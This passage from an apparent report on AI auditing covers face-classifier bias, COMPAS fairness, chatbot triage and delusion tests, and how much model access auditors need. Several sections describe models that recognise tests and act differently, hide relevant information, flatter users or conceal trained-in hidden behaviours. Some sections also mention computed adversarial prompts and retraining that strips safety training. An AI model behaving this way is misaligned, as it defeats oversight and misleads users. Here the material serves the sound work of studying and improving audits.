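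This is a specific fault that Amazon could probably fix by training Rufus on such sentences. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 144 prompts were variants of a much smaller number of questions, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English means little, since the program that wrote the dialect prompts left many of those unchanged. Because a program wrote the dialects, Harvey and colleagues claim only that Rufus handles certain text worse, not that they have shown it serves Black Americans or Singaporeans worse. They report no reply from Amazon.

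They also tried a cheaper method, building a copy of Rufus from another company's model and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy matched the real product more than 90% of the time in whether its answers sounded unsure. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not have revealed the problem with the jackets.

A useless answer about a jacket does little harm, but the same fault in a chatbot that gives tax advice would be more serious.

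### *Gender Shades* and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the most influential labelled benchmark in this field, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The companies have long since replaced those products, so the benchmark is now of historical interest.

Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that had many women in parliament and between them a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers then grouped as lighter or darker. In April and May 2017 they tested the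 three products on the portraits. The products made these errors:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The choice of people to test on mattered as much as breaking down the results by group. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one of the older collections, compared with 21.3% of the parliamentarians. If Microsoft's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error on that collection would have been about 2.2%, which few customers would have worried about.

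The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were clear and consistent and included many darker- and lighter-skinned people. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and no more than 5.7% of any other group.

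The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% for Microsoft, about 4% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. (IBM had reported 3.5% on its own version of the test, counting only the answers its software was at least 99% confident about.) Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos, a smaller company. Neither company's software made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

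There is some evidence that naming companies in public makes them fix their products, though it does not prove it. The audited companies' new versions improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released theirs. In 2018, products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as the audited companies' products had in 2017.

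But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved over the same period. They also make a poor control group, because Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos for its public engagement with *Gender Shades*, so the publicity had certainly reached it. The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from that of a private warning. IBM had results from an updated version ready by the public launch, which suggests that it started work before anyone had named it, although it knew that publication was coming. The companies could also have tuned their software to this test, since the published paper explained how to assemble the same portraits.

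The follow-up shows that the companies could remove much of the error within months, and that the audit probably prompted them to do so. Measuring the effect of the publicity itself would require testing more companies, warning all of them, and publicly naming a randomly chosen subset.

### Answer keys for chatbots

When testers show a system a portrait of a known politician, they have a right answer to check its output against. Much of what people ask chatbots has no right answer, so testers choose questions whose answers they can check against an official record or with a panel of experts.

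Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, then looked up the names in government registers. Without web search, only 11% of the doctors that a version of GPT-5.6 recommended matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 64% with search. The financial firms it recommended without search were up to 3.6 times as likely as firms in general to have disclosed misconduct, while those it recommended with search were less likely than average to have done so. Ibrahim and Zaki used the API, so the figures may not hold for ChatGPT.

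A recent example of experts supplying the answers is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give people health advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* that February, describes how clinicians wrote 60 cases and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These included a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days.

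The conditions also made it a paired test. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the patient's race and gender had no significant effect, but playing down the symptoms had a very large one, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 20% of recommendations would otherwise have been for less urgent care, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 75%. A tester who had looked only for discrimination could therefore have passed a product that missed half the emergencies.

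OpenAI said it welcomed independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. In an earlier news release quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026), it had said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That is a weak defence here, because the researchers were testing its advice on how urgently to see a doctor, which a worried person is likely to ask about.

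### Long conversations about delusions

In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots seemed to have fed people's delusions. Testers could not have found this by sending single questions, so for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated 56 conversations with ChatGPT, each lasting 20 turns.

The study used fourteen opening messages. Some were about vaccine or UFO conspiracies, some suggested psychosis or mania, and others proposed pseudo-scientific theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Each opening went to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the chat product and through the API. For the chat product, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy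 or treating a delusion as true. They also rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In the chat product, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for strength. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, and then a fake official denial. GPT-5 was better but still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a real user would probably need it more.

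API tests were again a poor indication of how the chat product behaved. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. The test date made an even bigger difference. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. By early October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name had not changed, so an audit can be out of date before it is published.

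Since both models faced the same openings, this is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 was the safer model. It is much weaker evidence of how often real users met such behaviour, because Kirgis and colleagues had not checked Kimi's performance against real conversations, and people in distress may talk to a chatbot for far longer than 20 turns. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours, though the main results were the same with either grader. The researchers report no reply from OpenAI to their findings. They write, about the earlier news stories, that AI companies said they were trying to curb the problem but tended to dismiss the worst cases as individual tragedies.

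Conversations donated by users would fill some of these gaps. *DelusionEval* (2026) criticises several earlier tests, including that of Kirgis and colleagues, for not using real exchanges between users and chatbots. Donated records can show what a chatbot told someone over several weeks, with its memory of previous conversations turned on. But people choose whether to donate, and users harmed by a chatbot may be much more willing to do so than contented users, or much less willing because they are ashamed. Donations are therefore a bad basis for estimating how common a harm is. They also don't show what the chatbot would have said to a different person, unless a researcher replays the conversation with one detail changed.

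### Where testers get their hypotheses

The people a system affects often have a better idea than researchers of which inputs to try. For example, a nurse who was refused a loan after applying at the end of a night shift might suggest testing the time of application. *Gender Shades* began in a similar way, when Buolamwini, then a graduate student, found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

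Many people would ask "This jacket machine washable?", but a tester who doesn't speak that way might never type it. Harvey and colleagues think it is best for speakers of a dialect to write the prompts, but they used a program because recruiting people takes time and money. The program mostly changed grammar, whereas speakers would also have used their own vocabulary and perhaps asked questions that Amazon hadn't published.

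Campaigners sometimes gather people's experiences before anyone designs a test. The Algorithmic Justice League, for instance, has studied how travellers experience face scans at American airports. Such accounts can reveal problems that a benchmark would never measure, such as a traveller not realising that she could refuse the scan. The group has also studied whether "bug bounties", rewards software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, could work for algorithmic harms.

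Complaints are more useful for deciding what to test than for establishing what happened. A lack of complaints isn't very reassuring, because applicants rarely learn how a screening system rated them.

Testers can also get ideas for tests from a company's instructions to its product, when these leak or the company publishes them. For *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) read the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One told the chatbot never to say that it was an AI language model. A tester who has read that instruction can open an account and ask the chatbot whether it is human.

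## What outside tests miss and what more access adds

Few testers get to read the instructions given to an AI product. The rest have to guess what to test, and even thousands of tests can miss a rare harm.

### Rare harms

Suppose a tester holds 3,000 conversations with a chatbot, and it never advises anyone to stop taking prescribed medicine. It might still do so occasionally. If the chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of 3,000 in a row without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value she can't rule out is therefore:

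(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after any large number of tests without a failure, the limit is about 3 divided by that number. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 million conversations would include about 10,000 cases of dangerous advice. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million conversations without a failure.

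Even then, the limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the tester recognises every failure. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the chatbot gives the bad advice only after 50 turns and she always stops at 20, her clean results put no limit on how often this happens.

Choosing test inputs deliberately, as with the night-shift loan applications, can work much better than adding more random ones, but only for harms that somebody already suspects. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that there are none, unless the tester makes further assumptions about the system.

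### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

People with plenty of data can still disagree about whether it reveals a fault. The best-known example is COMPAS, Northpointe's software for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica reporters used a public-records request to obtain two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a defendant as reoffending if court or jail records showed a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk".

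| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, out of those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, out of those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, out of those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both races, since roughly six in ten defendants of each race who received one went on to reoffend.

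Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that software can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on an identity:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, and v is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people. In both, v is 60% and the false negative rate is 40%. Half of Group A reoffends, compared with a fifth of Group B. The false positive rates are then:

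Group A: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 40%

Group B: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 10%

In Group A, the software correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't. In Group B, it correctly flags 120 of the 200 who reoffend and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who don't. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. To cut Group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the flag as reliable, the software would have to miss 85% of the people in that group who reoffend.

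In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a risk label that meant the same chance of reoffending for both races would unavoidably produce some imbalance in the errors.

The arithmetic doesn't settle which standard matters more. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. Northpointe dismissed the wrong predictions as being of no practical use to criminal justice workers, but they matter to a defendant who stays in jail because of one. Equalising the false positive rates, though, might mean treating two defendants with the same predicted risk differently because of their race. Much depends on how officials use the score. Chouldechova analyses cases where a high score brings a harsher penalty,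 and notes that elsewhere it brings extra help, where a false positive may do little harm.

ProPublica also made an argument that the identity doesn't refute. After the reporters controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. The reporters' regression left out defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which are used to calculate the score, so it isn't conclusive either.

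An error in assembling the dataset also inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but the 63% and 59% in the table are probably too high, so the error affects Northpointe's side of the argument more than ProPublica's. All the figures also measure reoffending by arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, even a correct dataset would exaggerate the difference in reoffending.

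Northpointe had complete access to its own software and still disagreed with ProPublica about what counted as bias, so white-box access would not have ended their dispute.

### The Apple Card

Access did help with the Apple Card, where a regulator investigated customers' suspicions of discrimination and found no evidence of it. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he and his wife had a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

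Spouses often have quite different credit histories, even if they seem like a matched pair. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. An outsider would have struggled to run a proper paired test, because a credit application draws on a real person's history and a tester can't easily invent two identical histories.

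The department had the power to look further, and it read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank intentionally judged them by a different standard. In a regression analysis, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

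The department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact. It did find that the bank had served its customers badly, because staff had not explained the credit limits and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. American law did not require the bank to explain the limits, since lenders must give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit.

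The finding is credible but narrow. The department published no detailed regression results, so readers can't check its analysis. Comparing women and men with equivalent credit characteristics also misses any discrimination that shaped those characteristics. If lenders once preferred to put mortgages in husbands' names, the wives now have thinner credit histories, and a model that treats all thin histories alike will still offer the wives less credit. The department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when a lender complies with the law.

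### Misleading answers and models that recognise tests

An outside test is informative only if the tester gets the same answers as everyone else. A dishonest firm could recognise the auditor's account and connect it to a better-behaved version of the product, or hand over an unrepresentative selection of records. As Casper and colleagues mention, a firm that knew the test questions in advance could also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

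A subtler way for the hostile lender to cheat is to secretly change the postcode on an auditor's application from Eastgate before scoring it, then report 630 points instead of 580. The model really did produce the 630, so the number wouldn't look wrong. The auditor might catch the lender by sending some applications through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results, provided the lender couldn't tell which accounts were hers.

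A test of a language model can mislead even when the developer is honest, because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports an experiment it ran with OpenAI. The model, o3, wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and the researchers edited that reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

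Edits in opposite directions had opposite effects, which is fairly good evidence that recognising a test changed what o3 did. Without the edits, o3 misbehaved in 13.2% of cases, so a tester would still have found the problem but underestimated it by almost half.

That experiment required access to the model's reasoning, but newer models may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and detected unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6 when the company suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests.

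Apollo Research concludes that evaluators with only black-box access should assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects the results. That goes beyond the evidence, since the measured rates of test recognition are mostly low. Apollo would also benefit from the wider access it recommends. But it seems right on the narrower point that a tester who sees only outputs usually can't tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has noticed the test.

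### Four kinds of access

Auditors distinguish kinds of access by what they can inspect or change. The hostile lender is a convenient example.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she could learn about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | An application loses 50 points if it comes from Eastgate |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close an application came to the opposite decision |
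| White-box | The model's weights and activations, with the ability to retrain it | Exactly where the model subtracts the 50 points |
| Documentary | Code, training data, internal test results and records, and staff who can answer questions | The head of credit asked for "something that deals with Eastgate" |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the values it calculates while processing an input. Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, is separate from the other kinds, so an auditor could read every email at the lender without being able to run the model.

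Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, partly because it makes the worst failures hard to find. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, and repeat the calculation until it gives one. A black-box tester has to try changes and see what happens. The prompts that such calculations produce often look like gibberish, so someone typing plausible questions would be very unlikely to hit on them. (Black-box testers can borrow the technique. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had calculated them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed ones.)

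An auditor who can retrain a model can also check whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. Several research groups have almost completely undone a model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of new examples. This matters if customers can retrain the model or if someone steals the weights.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. She could hold thousands of conversations with it and still miss the ones in which it does. But if she could show that the model's activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, she would have a much better reason to think that it can't pander to them.

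Internal documents help auditors decide what to test. If they show that the training data came from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor can test for the biases that group would probably have introduced. The company's own test results show what it has already checked and how it responded to the problems it found. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

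Casper and colleagues mostly survey what the techniques can do and don't compare audits done with and without them. They also concede that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are imperfect, and that researchers have thoroughly explained those workings only for simple tasks. The auditor who wants to rule out political pandering would find it hard to prove that she had looked everywhere.

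Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access provides evidence about the particular system under audit, works for any model design and carries less risk than deeper access. This position is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs more. But Cen and Alur go too far in describing black-box results as guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the company treats testers like other users and the model behaves the same way for both.

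### Objections from companies

Companies resist deeper access because it might expose trade secrets and people's private information, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Black-box access also carries these risks, since researchers have used it to extract training data from models and work out some of their characteristics, but deeper access probably makes them worse.

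*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that giving outside evaluators more access has drawbacks. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and structure, and details of its safety filters would help anyone trying to get round them. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes up staff time.

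To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues propose restricting how auditors use their access. A company can run an auditor's tests on its own servers without letting her copy the weights, have her work in a secure room on its premises, give her a temporary account, and make her sign a confidentiality agreement. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They add that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may be a bigger source of leaks than any auditor.

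These replies address concerns about trade secrets well, but they are less effective on privacy. Users may object to an outsider reading their conversations even if she promises not to repeat them. Some tools would let auditors analyse data without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues think they probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Auditors also need enough time to use their access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, on terms that Anthropic set.

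Google made a different objection when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. More recent experiments suggest that whether such tests are better depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Whether more queries can replace access

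Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor without deeper access could compensate with more queries or more computing power. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three kinds of audit. They varied the probes' depth of access, number of queries and size, and measured how well they did.

In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

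This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs needs no further access to estimate it. Google's argument was reasonable for this kind of audit.

The results were very different when the probe had to detect substituted answers. In this test, the developer of a small classifier sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input, much as the hostile lender might. The researchers picked the closest input that got the opposite prediction with similar confidence, to make the false answer plausible.

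The probe's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only predictions, it scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it used. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which input the classifier really processed.

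Even with all this access, the average was only about 0.7, so the probe was often wrong. The simulated developer was also fairly cooperative, since it handed over the real internal values for the substituted input. A developer who falsified those values to match the original query would be harder to catch, although falsifying many layers consistently would take more work than changing one answer.

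For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In conversations from an existing dataset, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More examples helped, but didn't fully replace access. A probe trained on 3,000 conversations without any internal layers scored 0.90, while one with a single layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92. With one layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98. Mistral was the exception to these averages. Its probes continued to gain from deeper layers, and extra examples could make up for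 having no internal access.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on others. One unfamiliar kind involved a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Another involved a model answering differently than it would under neutral conditions, and on this kind the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More training examples often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, and more access had the same effect for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, which would not help them detect lies told for other reasons.

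This is discouraging for auditors, who won't know beforehand what kind of lie a model tells and would also need confirmed lies to train a probe on. A probe that scores 0.99 in development could reassure everyone and still fail on a kind of lie missing from the development data.

The fairness and substitution results come from very small classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data. They show that the value of access can vary greatly with the task, but the numbers may not apply to a commercial hiring screener, let alone a chatbot. The lie-detection models were realistic, but the conversations came from a benchmark. Some charts show the best of 64 runs, and an auditor who didn't already know the right answers couldn't tell which run was best. Goyal and colleagues did not test documentary access, so their study doesn't show whether a week of reading emails would help an auditor more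 than access to another layer of activations.

### Auditing games

Another way to measure the value of access is to hide a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how its training awarded points, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not find the objective.

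This is suggestive, but only one team had the restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. If reading the training data revealed the objective, the result mainly supports documentary access.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator in a larger version. They trained 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

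With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, mostly because it didn't use the tool.

White-box tools helped with only some models. On the group easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often gave false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

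These results suggest that more access doesn't always make an audit better. An auditor has to find what matters in a large amount of internal data and form the right hypothesis from it, which this agent often failed to do. A more capable agent might do better. The black-box tools also gave the agent more access than the name suggests, because they let it write part of the model's reply and switch off the chat format, which ordinary chat products don't usually allow. None of the set-ups gave the agent the training data, so *AuditBench* can't show why Marks's better-equipped teams succeeded.

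In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied the same approach to medical bias. They trained versions of a smaller Llama model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models, with and without tools for inspecting their internals. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

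All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias. For age bias, the tool meant to make a model more honest again made the auditor less effective, lowering its score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning. A real biased model might not mention them.

The way researchers plant a fault can also affect how easy it is to find. Some training methods damaged the models' general abilities, and greater damage was associated with the tools revealing more for some biases and less for others. Success at finding planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to success at finding natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace also gave the medical auditor a considerable head start by beginning each investigation with ten cases in which the model had given a biased answer.

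## What makes an examiner independent

Unlike investigators in an auditing game, a professional auditor may have several reasons to keep quiet about a hidden fault she finds. Her client could go elsewhere next year, for example, or her contract could stop her publishing. People usually call an examiner independent if she doesn't work for the organisation she examines, but she can also be influenced by whoever chose her, pays her, decides what she may look at, controls what she publishes, or could punish her for an unwelcome finding.

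An auditor from outside the company can still lack independence. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Outsider Oversight*, HireVue commissioned ORCAA's audit of its hiring software and controlled the scope. It also handled all public communication about the results, and anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. In practice, an outside audit on such terms may be no different from an internal one.

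An internal examiner depends on the company for her salary but may be independent in other ways. The company could guarantee her job for five years, let her choose which products to examine and promise to publish whatever she writes. Google gave researchers on its internal AI team enough freedom to write critiques of large language models but, according to Raji, Xu and colleagues, then blocked publication and dismissed them.

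Evidence from other industries suggests that an examiner's ties to the party being examined can affect the findings. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to pick a lenient one, and testing stations that sell other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed emissions limits. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Auditors from the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

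### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

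For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
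3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeats earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. They found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new rules, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

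About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings just above the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest audits therefore gave the worst offenders a strong reason to clean up but gave other plants very little. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings, since capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.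 Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonus seems to have helped, since auditors' pollution readings jumped when it began. The changes may also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if the fee were paid from a central pool. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

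In 2015 the state adopted random assignment, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a say in who audits whom. According to J-PAL, the plants pay for their own audits at a fixed price. Apparently a company can fund its own examination without much danger if it can't choose the examiner or bargain over the fee. However, nobody has tested this arrangement against the one that uses a central pool.

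### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest they describe seems likely to exist in AI auditing too, because an auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to please her client, but their remedy is harder to transfer.

Repeat readings worked because two people measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Two auditors who assess whether a chatbot manipulates its users may honestly disagree, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing what the other will write. Repeat readings would suit a measurement such as a hiring tool's error rate on a fixed set of applications, though someone would still have to preserve the version the first auditor tested so that the second could test it too.

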